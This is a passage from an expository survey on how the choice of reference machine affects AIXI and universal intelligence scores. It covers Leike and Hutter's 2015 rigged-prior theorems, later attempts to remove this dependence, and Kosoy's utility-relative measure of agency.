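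The Gödel prior doesn't affect AIXI, because AIXI doesn't rely on proofs. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated, since a simpler procedure can approximate a nearly optimal AIXI using estimates that converge as it runs longer. The Gödel prior doesn't affect this procedure either, but the indifference and dogmatic priors still affect it, as they affect AIXI.

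## 2015: how far the score itself can be moved

A policy's universal intelligence is its value in the universal mixture, so changing the mixture changes the score directly. Leike and Hutter showed that, for any ε > 0, an AIXI built on one machine scores below ε on some other machine where the maximum is above 1 − ε. They also showed that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores within ε of the maximum on some machine.

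### The lowest and highest scores

On every reference machine, all scores lie strictly between 0 and 1. One computable environment gives a reward of 1 in every cycle whatever the agent does, and another always gives 0. Both have positive weight, so the first keeps every policy's score above 0 and the second keeps it below 1. If each has a weight of 2^(−10), for example, all scores lie between about 0.001 and 0.999.

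AIXI has the highest score on its own machine, and the policy that minimises expected reward in the same mixture has the lowest. Leike and Hutter call this policy AIXI's twin sister. Scoring as low as the twin is as hard as scoring as high as AIXI, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a perfect minimiser into a perfect maximiser. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose a prior that treats rewards symmetrically, so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2.

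No program can compute AIXI or its twin, and no computable policy reaches either extreme exactly. But computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any score that some policy attains. For any policy, a program can store the policy's actions for the first k cycles in a table, follow the table for those cycles, and then repeat a single action forever. The program and the original policy can differ in value only through rewards after cycle k. With γ = 0.95, these rewards make up less than 0.001 of the total once k reaches 135, so a program that stores AIXI's actions for the first 135 cycles scores within 0.001 of AIXI.

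The table has to list an action for every sequence of responses the environment might give. Even with only two possible responses per cycle, it has about 4 × 10^40 entries, and there is no general method for working them out. The theorem requires only that some program contain the table, and one does because the table is finite. An agent can therefore get a nearly maximal score without learning or planning. Legg and Hutter had accepted this consequence when they discussed Block's conversation machine.

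### A gap in the middle

Attainable scores need not be spread evenly between the two extremes. Suppose that ν is one of Hutter's heaven-and-hell environments, where starting with action a leads to heaven and starting with action b leads to hell. By the mixing lemma,

ξ′ = 0.999 · ν + 0.001 · ξ

is a universal mixture. A policy that starts with a scores more than 0.999 in it, and a policy that starts with b scores less than 0.001. No policy scores anything in between, and nothing an agent does after its first action can change its score by more than 0.001.

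Leike later restricted this result to deterministic policies. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between a and b scores about 0.5. More generally, a policy can choose at random, once at the start, whether to act as AIXI or as its twin. Adjusting the odds can produce any score from the lowest to the highest.

### Giving AIXI a score below 0.001

The same kind of environment can also rig the measure against a given AIXI. Suppose this AIXI uses an ordinary mixture ξ and a fixed tie-breaking rule, and let a₁ be its first action. Define ν so that a₁ leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. With ε = 0.001, the rigged mixture is again ξ′ = 0.999 · ν + 0.001 · ξ.

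AIXI takes a₁ and gets nothing in ν. Its value in ξ is at most 1, so

Υ′(AIXI) = 0.999 · 0 + 0.001 · V(AIXI, ξ) ≤ 0.001.

For any policy π that starts with a different action,

Υ′(π) = 0.999 · 1 + 0.001 · V(π, ξ) ≥ 0.999.

The maximum is therefore at least 0.999, which completes the proof. A smaller ε works in the same way.

Hibbard had also built a machine on which a rival beats AIXI, but his environment contained a table of AIXI's actions over many cycles. The 2015 proof uses a single action and no other fact about AIXI, so it applies to every deterministic policy.

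Hibbard's favoured environment had a weight of only 1/2, because Υ counts just the shortest program for each environment and that program has at least one bit. One can avoid this limit with ten versions of ν that differ only in their observations. The programs 1, 01, 001 and so on, up to nine zeros followed by a 1, run one version each, and a prefix of ten zeros passes the rest of the program to the ordinary machine. The ten versions have a combined weight of 1023/1024, which is just over 0.999.

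The ten zeros are a 10-bit interpreter for the ordinary machine, so by the invariance theorem a score can fall by a factor of at most 1,024. If AIXI scored 0.8 on the ordinary machine, it would score about 0.0008 on the rigged one, which is close to the largest drop the theorem allows.

### Rebuilding AIXI near the minimum

AIXI can also be made to score close to the minimum by changing its own reference machine and leaving the measure's machine fixed. Some computable policy π scores within ε/2 of the minimum on the ordinary machine, such as a long enough table of the twin's first actions. A different machine can give AIXI a dogmatic prior, under which it expects hell if it deviates from π. With a suitable prior of this kind, AIXI's value is within ε/2 of π's in every environment, so its score on the ordinary machine is within ε of the minimum.

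This agent still has the highest score on its own machine, but on the ordinary machine it scores almost as low as an agent that tries to avoid reward.

### Doing nothing

A dogmatic prior can also bring any computable policy close to the maximum. Let π be the policy of always taking the same idle action. In Leike's version of the prior, the mixture is

ξ′ = ε · ξ + (1 − ε) · ρ,

where ρ behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives no reward once it leaves. The idle policy has the same value in ρ as in ξ, so its score on the new machine is the same as on the old one. Another policy may do better in ξ, but ξ has a weight of only ε. In ρ it cannot do better, because it earns what π earns until it leaves π and nothing afterwards. No policy can therefore beat π by more than ε.

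The idle policy ranks near the top here because the other policies' scores fall, and its own score can still be poor. Using the first-action environment and letting the idle action lead to heaven raises its score too. The table compares the two machines for ε = 0.001, assuming that AIXI scores 0.8 and the idle policy 0.3 on the ordinary machine, and that AIXI's first action is not the idle one.

| Policy | Ordinary machine | AIXI's first action leads to hell, others to heaven | Any departure from idleness leads to hell |
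|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI built on the ordinary machine | 0.8 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Always idle | 0.3 | 0.9993 | 0.3 |
| Best possible policy | 0.8 | at most 0.9998 | at most 0.3005 |

In the middle column, every policy that idles in the first cycle scores at least 0.999, whatever it does later. But with the dogmatic machine in the last column, an agent that idles at first and then starts to act loses most of its remaining reward.

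### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI is Pareto optimal on every machine, so none of these constructions affects that result. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) counted it among the important results in favour of AIXI's universal optimality, but conceded that these results were not strong enough to remove all doubt. He wrote that the difficulty was to find a notion of optimality that is demanding but that some agent can still satisfy. Pareto optimality is not demanding, because Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

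A policy π fails to be Pareto optimal only if some rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a rival must choose a different action from π after some history. We can build an environment that repeats that history's observations and rewards whatever the agent does, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than the rival, so the rival doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

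Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because they favor π over rival policies. A buddy environment is computable even if π is not, since its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

Suppose a two-armed bandit pays 0.3 for the left arm and 0.9 for the right. The policy π always pulls left, while a rival pulls left three times and then right forever. With γ = 0.95, the rival's value in this bandit is higher by about 0.51. The buddy environment pays 0.3 for each of the first three pulls. From the fourth pull on, it always pays 1 if that pull was left and 0 if it was right, so π's value there is higher by about 0.86. Most people would still call the rival the better player, since the buddy environment is so contrived. But the rival does not Pareto-dominate π, because it would have to do at least as well in every environment, including contrived ones.

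By the same proof, the policy that minimises reward where AIXI maximises it is also Pareto optimal. Leike extended the theorem to policies that choose actions at random, using an action that π takes more often than the policy it is compared with. Excluding complicated environments also does little to avoid the result, because a buddy environment needs only finitely many hidden states.

Saying that the gain of 0.51 matters more than the loss of 0.86 requires weighting the environments. Hutter had defined a version of Pareto optimality that uses such weights. A policy is balanced Pareto optimal if switching to any other policy never gives a positive weighted sum of gains and losses. These are exactly the policies with the highest Υ, so the criterion again depends on the reference machine.

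### What is left of the claims for AIXI

Leike and Hutter reviewed the existing notions of optimality for general agents. The table follows their list, with an updated entry on strong asymptotic optimality.

| Notion | Requirement | Result for the class of all computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest possible value in the environment the agent is actually in | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
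| Pareto optimality | No rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy has it |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest Υ | AIXI has it on its own machine, but not on every machine |
| Self-optimisation | Average reward approaches the best possible in every environment | No policy has it |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Value converges with probability 1 to the best still possible | No deterministic policy has it, but a randomised one can |
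| Weak asymptotic optimality | The shortfall in value, averaged over time, goes to zero | Some agents have it, but AIXI does not |

The 2015 paper listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter, but that theorem covers only deterministic policies. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed a randomised agent that achieves strong asymptotic optimality, provided its horizon stays bounded. Randomising helps because an agent can explore with a probability that shrinks towards zero and still explore infinitely often, for instance with probability 1/t in cycle t.

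Asymptotic optimality is easier to satisfy than self-optimisation because it compares the agent with the best any agent could do from the same position. An agent that has entered hell passes this test, since no action can help it any more. Leike also considered regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy in hindsight. Traps such as hell make it impossible to keep average regret close to zero in every computable environment.

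Hutter's main claim in 2003 was that AIXI is universally optimal, meaning that no program could solve or learn problems significantly faster, counted in cycles. In 2012 he still thought AIXI was probably optimal in stronger senses than those he had proved. In his thesis, Leike describes the new results as a serious challenge to the 2003 claim, because AIXI's remaining optimality results were either trivial or dependent on the prior. On this view, AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

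Hutter had already offered a more modest defence, that AIXI is optimal by construction because it is the best policy given weights of 2^(−K). Statisticians use similar reasoning for bandits. They assume that every payout probability is equally likely beforehand, and widely accept the policy with the highest expected reward as optimal. This defence survives the 2015 theorems, but it only shows that AIXI is optimal for one prior. Unlike the uniform prior for bandits, the weights 2^(−K) are not definite until someone chooses a reference machine.

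More recent statements of the theory take account of this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, says that AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. It adds that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, because of the invariance theorem, but that the choice may matter in practice. The 2015 theorems imply that, for an agent that chooses its own actions, the choice of machine can matter in the limit too, because a dogmatic AIXI may never gather the evidence that would correct its prior.

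### Choosing the machine after the policy

All three results about scores construct a machine to suit a given policy or measure. No single machine can make every AIXI score badly, because an AIXI built on a machine always has the highest score on that machine. The indifference prior comes closest, since all policies tie under it over a finite lifetime. In a real test, testers who chose the reference machine after seeing the agents could put almost any agent at the top or the bottom. They could not target a particular agent this way if they announced the machine before anyone submitted an agent.

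One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the paper concluded, more bleakly, from the rigged measure that an adversary can pick an environment that defeats AIXI, whatever programming language AIXI uses. This is true, but it applies to any deterministic agent, because the adversary only has to know the agent's first action.

The theorems prove that bad machines exist, but they don't show whether ordinary machines are bad. Leike and Hutter describe the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors as unnatural. Two participants in the LessWrong discussion shared the instinct that the problem would arise only in a language designed to cause it, and that an everyday language such as C++ should be safe, though one of them noted that this was not a proof. The constructions don't settle the matter, because they don't estimate how much an agent's score would change between two languages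 that weren't designed to change it.

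## 2006–2026: attempts to remove the dependence

The 2015 theorems show that bad reference machines exist, but they don't define a good one. Several researchers have looked for a natural machine, one that is unbiased by some objective criterion. Others have changed the agent so that a bad machine does less harm, or changed how agents are compared.

### Limits on states and symbols

One remedy Legg and Hutter mentioned was to allow only simple reference machines. A Turing machine is defined by a finite table that lists, for each combination of internal state and tape symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Limiting the number of states and symbols limits the size of the table. A tight limit would exclude Hibbard's chess machine, because encoding the rules of chess requires a large table.

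Many machines would remain, since two symbols and 20 states allow about 10^77 transition tables, although most are not universal. A few extra states are also enough to introduce a small bias, such as swapping a 2-bit program with a 3-bit one, which reversed the ranking of the agents that always go left and always go right.

Requiring the smallest universal machine would not settle the choice, because size depends on both states and symbols. Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that two states are enough if there are enough symbols, and that two symbols are enough if there are enough states. Comparing sizes therefore requires deciding how many symbols count as much as one state. The machine's transition table also doesn't specify which marks on the tape stand for "left" and which for "right". Swapping those labels adds no states, but it exchanges the program lengths of the environments that reward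 "left" and those that reward "right".

The tests on variants of the BF machine suggest that similar small machines often give comparable results for general-purpose learners, but the tests do not provide a reason to prefer one of those machines to the others.

### Müller's random walk

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to derive a preference from the machines themselves, using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. For example, the contrived machine described earlier prints one particular string of a million random bits when its program starts with 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine. It needs one bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

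Reading input can turn one machine into another. For example, once the contrived machine has read a 1, it treats all further input as the ordinary machine would. Müller therefore studied a random walk among universal machines. The walk starts at any universal machine, which receives random bits one at a time and may become a different machine after each bit. If one of the two possible bits would make the machine non-universal, the walk takes the other.

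If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started, those shares, known as a stationary distribution, would be natural weights for the machines. Suppose there were only two machines, and the walk always moved from the contrived one to the ordinary one at the next step, but moved from the ordinary one to the contrived one with probability 2^(−20). It would then spend about one step in a million at the contrived machine. Averaging over machines with these weights would give every string a probability without anyone choosing a machine.

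When the walk covers all universal machines, no stationary distribution exists. Müller proved this with a sequence of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes Mᵢ₊₁. Every machine in the sequence is universal, because the zeros serve as an interpreter. M₁ turns into M₂ with probability 1/2, M₂ into M₃ with probability 3/4, and M₁₀ into M₁₁ with probability 1023/1024. The probability that the walk stays in the sequence forever is

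½ · ¾ · ⅞ · … ≈ 0.29.

A walk at M₁ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning. Since every universal machine can turn into every other, a walk starting at any of them may also never return, and the long-run share of each machine is zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it mostly turns into slightly modified copies of itself.

A second proof shows that the problem does not depend on this one odd sequence. If we swap two strings wherever a universal machine outputs them, such as a thousand zeros and some random string of a thousand bits, we get another universal machine. If we do this to all machines at once, the same bits still lead from each one to the next, so a stationary distribution would have to give both strings the same probability. This holds for any computable way of renaming strings, and renaming can turn a given string into infinitely many others. Infinitely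 many strings would then have the same positive probability, which is impossible because their sum would be infinite.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one fixed machine whenever a chosen word appears in its input. If the word has two bits, the fixed machine gets a weight of at least 1/4. But someone has to choose the word and the fixed machine. Renaming the outputs of a set that works gives another set that works, so no such set is the natural one.

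Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence must fail, because there is no privileged way to describe things as strings. A physicist measuring the complexity of a box of gas can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the two descriptions can differ in complexity. This is an argument rather than a theorem about all possible criteria, but it leaves any proposed criterion with two options. Either it is unaffected by renaming strings, and so can't rank a thousand zeros as simpler than a random string, or it favours some encoding, which then needs its own justification.

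For agents, one can rename actions as well as strings. The indifference prior's random key amounts to an average over every way of relabelling the two actions in each cycle, which gives all policies the same score. A measure that treats all such relabellings alike therefore cannot rank agents.

### Averaging over machines

Even if Müller's weights had existed, the average would have been another universal prior. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proves that a predictor that averages over all universal machines, using a set of weights called a hyperprior, is always a universal mixture, and that every universal mixture is such an average.

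The first half holds because each machine's mixture gives every source of data a positive weight, so the average does too. For the second half, let ξ be any universal mixture and c any average over machines. Since c is itself one of the sources in ξ, removing a little of its weight and rescaling the rest gives another universal mixture ξ′. Then ξ is mostly ξ′ plus a little of c, and both are averages over machines. A suitable hyperprior can therefore reproduce any universal prior, including a bad one. Young accepts that the choice of hyperprior matters in the same way as the choice of machine.

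For prediction, data can correct the choice of reference machine. Suppose a predictor sees many sequences drawn independently from one source, and the hyperprior gives that source a weight of 2^(−20). The predictor's total excess loss stays below 20 bits, however many sequences it sees. Over 1,000 sequences, that averages less than 0.02 bits per sequence. Young describes this as the predictor updating its machine to fit the data. An agent with a dogmatic prior has no guaranteed bound of this kind.

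### Short interpreters in both directions

Hutter suggested in 2005 that the reference machine should have a short interpreter on some ordinary machine U. Leike and Hutter considered also requiring that U have a short interpreter on the reference machine. The hope is that if both interpreters are short, no complicated and unusual environment will have a very short program on the reference machine.

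Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on these lengths for their own bad machines. In the table, K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself.

| Machine | Bits U needs to imitate it | Bits it needs to imitate U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of m cycles | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior for a policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

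The test excludes some of these machines. An indifference prior for a lifetime of 1,000 cycles needs 1,000 bits to imitate U, so a limit of 100 bits rules it out. The same limit rules out dogmatic priors for policies that need long programs, such as a large table of AIXI's actions.

But a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 needs only about 4 bits to imitate U. If π is the policy of always taking the same action, K(π) is small, and U can imitate the dogmatic machine with a program little longer than a description of U. A prior that makes AIXI idle could therefore pass a fairly strict test in both directions.

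The test's limit c on interpreter length guarantees the order of two agents only if the ratio of their scores exceeds 2^(2c). For scores of 0.6 and 0.3, c would have to be below half a bit. Since an interpreter has a whole number of bits, its length would have to be zero, which means that the two machines are the same.

Leike and Hutter also concede that the criterion only moves the choice to U. Closeness between machines is symmetric, so a person who began with the dogmatic machine and applied the same test would accept that machine and might reject ordinary machines too far from it.

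### Learning the machine

Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World*, gave up on a neutral reference machine a year before the theorems appeared. They wrote that the choice of machine is arbitrary and that any agent is super-intelligent on some machine. Occam's razor can't be true on every machine, so they treated it as an instruction to find a machine on which the environment and the good policies have short programs.

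Sunehag and Hutter's procedure improves a reference machine U step by step. It multiplies each program's length by the weight 2^(−length on U) and by the reward the program earns when it runs as a policy, then adds up the results. If a new machine U′ shortens the programs in a way that reduces this sum, with the weights still taken from U, then U′ replaces U. Sunehag and Hutter prove that a program drawn by coin flips then has a higher expected reward on U′ than on U.

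For example, suppose a 1-bit program earns 0.2, a 2-bit program earns 0.8, and all others earn nothing. The expected reward of a random program is 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.30, and the sum of weighted lengths is 0.1 · 1 + 0.2 · 2 = 0.5. Swapping the two programs' lengths lowers the sum to 0.4, with the weights 0.1 and 0.2 held fixed, and raises the expected reward to 0.45.

No one can compute the full sums, so in practice the procedure would use a sample of programs, which could include some written by people. Sunehag and Hutter compare the procedure to the way programming languages develop, when a routine that many good programs share becomes a single command.

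This gives a machine suited to the world that supplied the rewards, which may be what a designer needs. But if Υ were based on that machine, the score would mainly measure how well an agent suits that world, the same drawback as with the lifelike machines that Legg and Veness considered. Sunehag and Hutter also assume that the world returns to the same starting point after each trial, which is reasonable for a game but impossible in a world where mistakes are permanent.

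### Forcing the agent to explore

A bad prior does lasting harm only if the agent never gathers the evidence against it. BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, is AIXI with extra exploration. It normally takes the action AIXI would take, but when it expects exploring to change its beliefs by more than a threshold, it explores for about the length of its planning horizon. The threshold gradually falls to zero.

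BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, so its average shortfall in value goes to zero in every environment of the class. This holds on any reference machine because every universal prior gives the true environment positive weight. The agent's threshold for exploring falls over time, so it will eventually explore as long as exploring could still change its beliefs.

The choice of reference machine can still determine how long this takes. In the earlier bandit, a dogmatic agent with ε = 0.1 assigns 91% probability to the right arm leading to hell. One pull would settle this and yield about 0.44 bits of information. If the threshold in cycle t is 1/√t bits, the agent tries the right arm in cycle 6. With ε = 0.000001, the same pull yields only about 0.00002 bits, and the threshold takes more than 2 billion cycles to fall that low.

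Thompson sampling explores by drawing one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs. The agent acts as if it were the true one for about as long as it plans ahead, then draws again. Leike's thesis proves that the agent's expected shortfall from the best value still possible goes to zero, again on any reference machine. In the bandit with ε = 0.1, the agent draws the environment with hell with probability 10/11 and pulls left. Otherwise it draws an ordinary environment, in which the right arm may look better. With γ = 0.95, each draw lasts about 20 cycles, so the agent should try the right arm after a few hundred cycles on average.

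Sunehag and Hutter also proposed optimistic AIXI, which starts with a finite set of priors and evaluates each policy using the prior that gives it the highest expected reward. A dogmatic prior can't stop the agent from exploring if another prior in the set predicts more reward from exploring. However, a prior that greatly overestimates a policy's reward can lead the agent to choose that policy, even if all the other priors predict little reward from it.

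### When mistakes are permanent

Suppose action a always gives a reward of 0.5. In environment A, the first use of action b leads to heaven, and in environment B it leads to hell. An agent that has only used a can't tell which environment it is in.

To be asymptotically optimal in A, the agent must eventually use b, because otherwise it falls short by 0.5 forever. Until it does, its experiences in A and B are the same, so it will use b in B too and lose everything. Going to hell in B doesn't violate the guarantee, and any agent with such a guarantee in both environments must take this risk.

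AIXI uses b only if A has more than half of the combined weight of A and B, which depends on the reference machine. If B has 99.9% of that weight, AIXI always uses a. With the same weights, BayesExp expects to gain about 0.011 bits of information from trying b. Given a threshold of 1/√t, it therefore tries b after about 7,700 cycles, although it assigns a 99.9% probability to ending up in hell. Leike and Hutter likewise criticize BayesExp for having to take actions it knows will very probably be extremely harmful or dangerous.

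Exploration is much less risky if an agent can recover from every mistake. Leike proved that, under a condition of this kind, the average reward Thompson sampling loses compared with the best policy in hindsight goes to zero. Without such a condition, a designer has to choose between an agent that trusts its prior about untested actions and one that eventually tests them.

Changing the agent does not change Υ, so BayesExp's score still depends on the reference machine used to measure it. On its own reference machine, BayesExp can't score higher than AIXI, despite having an asymptotic guarantee. With discounting, an improvement that arrives after 2 billion cycles adds almost nothing to the score.

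### Environments as voters

Some researchers instead changed how agents are compared. Vanessa Kosoy's measure rates an agent relative to a particular utility function. Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* keeps the full range of environments but drops the numerical score, and determines only which of two agents is more intelligent.

Alexander treats an infinite list of environments as voters. Each votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie. The margin doesn't matter, much as Elo ratings in chess depend only on wins, draws and losses. Alexander defends ignoring the margin by noting that every environment has a copy in which all rewards are 10,000 times as large, so the size of a lead means little.

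A rule must then turn the votes into a result. The candidates are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal". Two conditions on the rule seem reasonable. If all voters prefer one candidate to another, the group should too, and the group's preference between two candidates should depend only on how the voters rank those two. By Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions when there are finitely many voters and at least three candidates. With infinitely many voters, other rules also satisfy them, and Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that each of these rules corresponds to a free ultrafilter.

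An ultrafilter is a collection of sets of environments, called winning coalitions. For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all remaining environments is a winning coalition, but not both. Adding environments to a winning coalition gives another winning coalition, and the overlap of two winning coalitions is also one. The ultrafilter is free if no single environment is a winning coalition, which implies that no finite set is. Agent A ranks above agent B if the environments in which A earns more form a winning coalition. The resulting order ranks every pair of agents and contains no cycles.

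Ranking agents with a free ultrafilter fixes the defect that Hibbard found in Υ, where a finite set of environments determines almost the whole score. Under a free ultrafilter, an agent's results in any finite number of environments do not affect its rank.

But the ranking now depends on the choice of ultrafilter. Suppose A earns more in the even-numbered environments and B in the odd-numbered ones. The ultrafilter contains exactly one of these two sets, and the agent that earns more on that set ranks higher, but nothing in the definition determines which set it is. More generally, every infinite set of environments belongs to some free ultrafilter, so if each of two agents does better than the other in infinitely many environments, either can rank higher. A reference machine can be written down, as Legg and Veness did with BF. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also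 that nobody can exhibit one, so in such a case we couldn't find out which agent ranks higher.

Free ultrafilters also reward breadth poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of intelligence as success in a wide range of environments. Alexander considers a team that acts like A if the first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. Suppose A earns 1 in every environment that starts with an even number and 0 in the rest, while B does the opposite. The team then earns 1 everywhere. But if the environments that start with an even number form a winning coalition, the team only ties with A, because the two earn the same in those environments and the others don't count.

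Alexander regards the dependence as an advantage, since different electorates may capture different kinds of intelligence. The approach also allows theorems that hold for every ultrafilter. For example, if A ranks above A′ and B above B′, then the team of A and B ranks above the team of A′ and B′. The proof relies on ignoring how much one agent outperforms another in each environment. With a numerical score, A's lead over A′ might come from large gains in environments where the team would follow B.

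### Treating reward and punishment alike

While comparing agents in this way, Alexander noticed that punishment complicates the ranking. If rewards are never negative and inaction earns nothing, an agent never does worse than a copy of it that stops acting once it has collected a total reward of 1. If an environment can punish the agent later, the copy sometimes does better, and which of the two ranks higher may depend on how much we dislike risk.

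One way to limit bias is to require that the prior be symmetric between reward and punishment, meaning that it gives each environment the same weight as its mirror image. With rewards between 0 and 1, the mirror image replaces each reward r with 1 − r. Legg and Veness achieved this symmetry in their test with a random bit that determines whether the sign of all rewards is reversed.

Alexander and Hutter worked out what follows from such a symmetry in 2021. A policy π also has a mirror image, which acts as π would if all past rewards had been reversed. When the mirror image of π meets the mirror image of μ, the actions and observations are the same as for π in μ, but the rewards are reversed. If environments never end and the weights add up to 1, then

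Υ(mirror image of π) = 1 − Υ(π).

A policy that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so it scores exactly 1/2 on every symmetric machine. We can't say the same of almost any other policy. Symmetry therefore rules out the machine on which the idle policy scored 0.9993. It also weakens the simplest dogmatic priors. If leaving an idle policy is as likely to lead to heaven as to hell, leaving is worth about 1/2, and the agent stays idle only while it expects to score higher by doing so.

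Even among symmetric reference machines, however, the ranking of agents that do respond to reward can depend on which machine is chosen. In one environment, the first reward is 1 whatever the agent does. If the second action repeats the first, all later rewards are 0, and if it differs, they are all 1. In the mirror image, the first reward is 0, and later rewards are all 1 if the agent repeats its action and 0 if it doesn't. A symmetric machine can give each of these environments a weight of 0.49 and an ordinary symmetric mixture the remaining 0.02. The table compares three agents with γ = 0.95, assuming they score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on the ordinary mixture.

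| Agent | Value in the environment | Value in its mirror image | Ordinary symmetric machine | Rigged symmetric machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a 1, switches after a 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Always repeats | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switches after a 1, repeats after a 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.96 |

The agent that acts sensibly drops to the lowest score, and its mirror image gets the highest. Adding a bit that reverses the rewards makes any machine symmetric, so requiring symmetry fixes the midpoint of the scale but leaves the choice of machine almost as open as before.

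### Claims that hold on every machine

Theorists usually avoid choosing a reference machine by proving only what is true of every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* describes this as normal practice in algorithmic information theory and applies it to its own theory, counting a result as a prediction only if it doesn't depend on the machine.

This works well for prediction because, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) points out, the probabilities that two machines assign to any string differ by at most a constant factor.

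*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained to approximate the mixture ξ of one machine and then tested under the prior of another. The guarantee keeps its form, and its constants depend only on the two machines, but they can still be large. If complexities on the two machines differ by up to c bits, the normalized weight of an environment can grow by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10.

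For agents, the same practice would leave almost no rankings. If two deterministic policies choose different actions after some history that both can reach, each has a buddy environment in which it does better than the other. By the mixing lemma, we can choose a machine that gives that environment as much weight as we like. In the earlier bandit example, the policy of always pulling left beat its more sensible rival by 0.86 in its buddy environment. A weight of 0.6 on that environment gives it a lead of about 0.51, and all other environments together can reduce this lead by at most 0.4. So no ranking of two such policies by Υ holds on every machine.

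Recent work on universal agents still starts from priors based on Kolmogorov complexity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls such weights a natural choice and sets an environment's weight by summing 2^(−K) over all the machines in a standard list that compute it. Genewein and colleagues write that the universal prior is not arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. Those principles support giving shorter programs more weight, but they don't determine which reference machine to use when measuring program length. Hutter, who worked on that report, had called the choice of machine arbitrary in the 2014 paper with Sunehag.

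*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the more basic step of using Occam's razor to justify the weighting. Hibbard had raised a similar doubt in 2008. A natural reference machine would not answer that objection, since it would fix the length of every program without showing that short programs deserve more weight.

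## After 2015: agency measured relative to a utility function

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, proposed looking for a goal that an agent's behaviour serves, instead of averaging its reward over all environments. Her measure is how complex a policy has to be to serve that goal as well as the agent does. A utility function U expresses the goal by assigning a number to each whole history, so it can describe goals other than collecting reward, such as keeping a lamp lit or visiting every room once.

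### Every policy is optimal for something

Under the simplest definition, a policy is goal-directed if it is optimal for some prior and some utility function. Kosoy pointed out that every policy meets this condition. For any policy π, let U be 1 for histories in which the agent always acted as π would, and 0 for all others. Then π is optimal. A dogmatic prior also makes π optimal, because under that prior any departure from π leads to hell. So a list of 1,000 actions chosen by coin flips counts as goal-directed, with the goal of playing exactly that list.

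A goal explains nothing here, because its description has to contain the whole list. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued that if a coin always lands heads, we can just say so without adding that it wants to. Kosoy's remedy was to accept a goal as an explanation only if it is much simpler than the behaviour it explains.

In the 2020 definition, a policy π has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

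complexity(π′) ≥ complexity(U) + charge(ζ) + g.

The penalty, measured in bits, grows as ζ moves away from the ordinary universal mixture ξ. A policy's g is the largest number for which some choice of U and ζ satisfies the condition.

The left-hand side covers every policy that does as well as π, so an agent gets no credit for complexity its goal doesn't need. If π takes 500 bits and a 60-bit policy does equally well on U, only the 60 bits count. Since π also does as well as itself, its g cannot exceed its complexity.

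### A puzzle with a 200-bit solution

Kosoy's first version, from May 2020, measured complexity by computing resources as well as program length. A program produces a circuit, and the circuit runs the policy. The complexity, C, adds up the length of the program, the size and memory of the circuit, and the time and memory the program needs to produce it. Time is counted logarithmically, and each resource has an adjustable weight. With a weight of 1, searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much to C as storing an n-bit answer.

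Suppose U is 1 if the agent's first 200 actions, read as bits, solve a certain puzzle, and 0 otherwise. A 50-bit program can check a solution in about 1,000 steps. The puzzle has only one solution, and no method finds it faster than trying strings one by one. The table includes only program length and the logarithm of the number of steps.

| | Length in bits | log₂ of steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
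| The goal (checking a solution) | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Policy that stores the solution | 200 | 8 | 208 |
| Policy that searches for it | 60 | 210 | 270 |

The shortest successful policy takes 208 bits to describe, and the goal takes 60. The ordinary prior adds no penalty, so an agent that solves the puzzle has a g of at least 208 − 60 = 148. The contrived goal "play exactly these 200 bits" would give it nothing, because that goal takes as many bits to describe as the stored solution.

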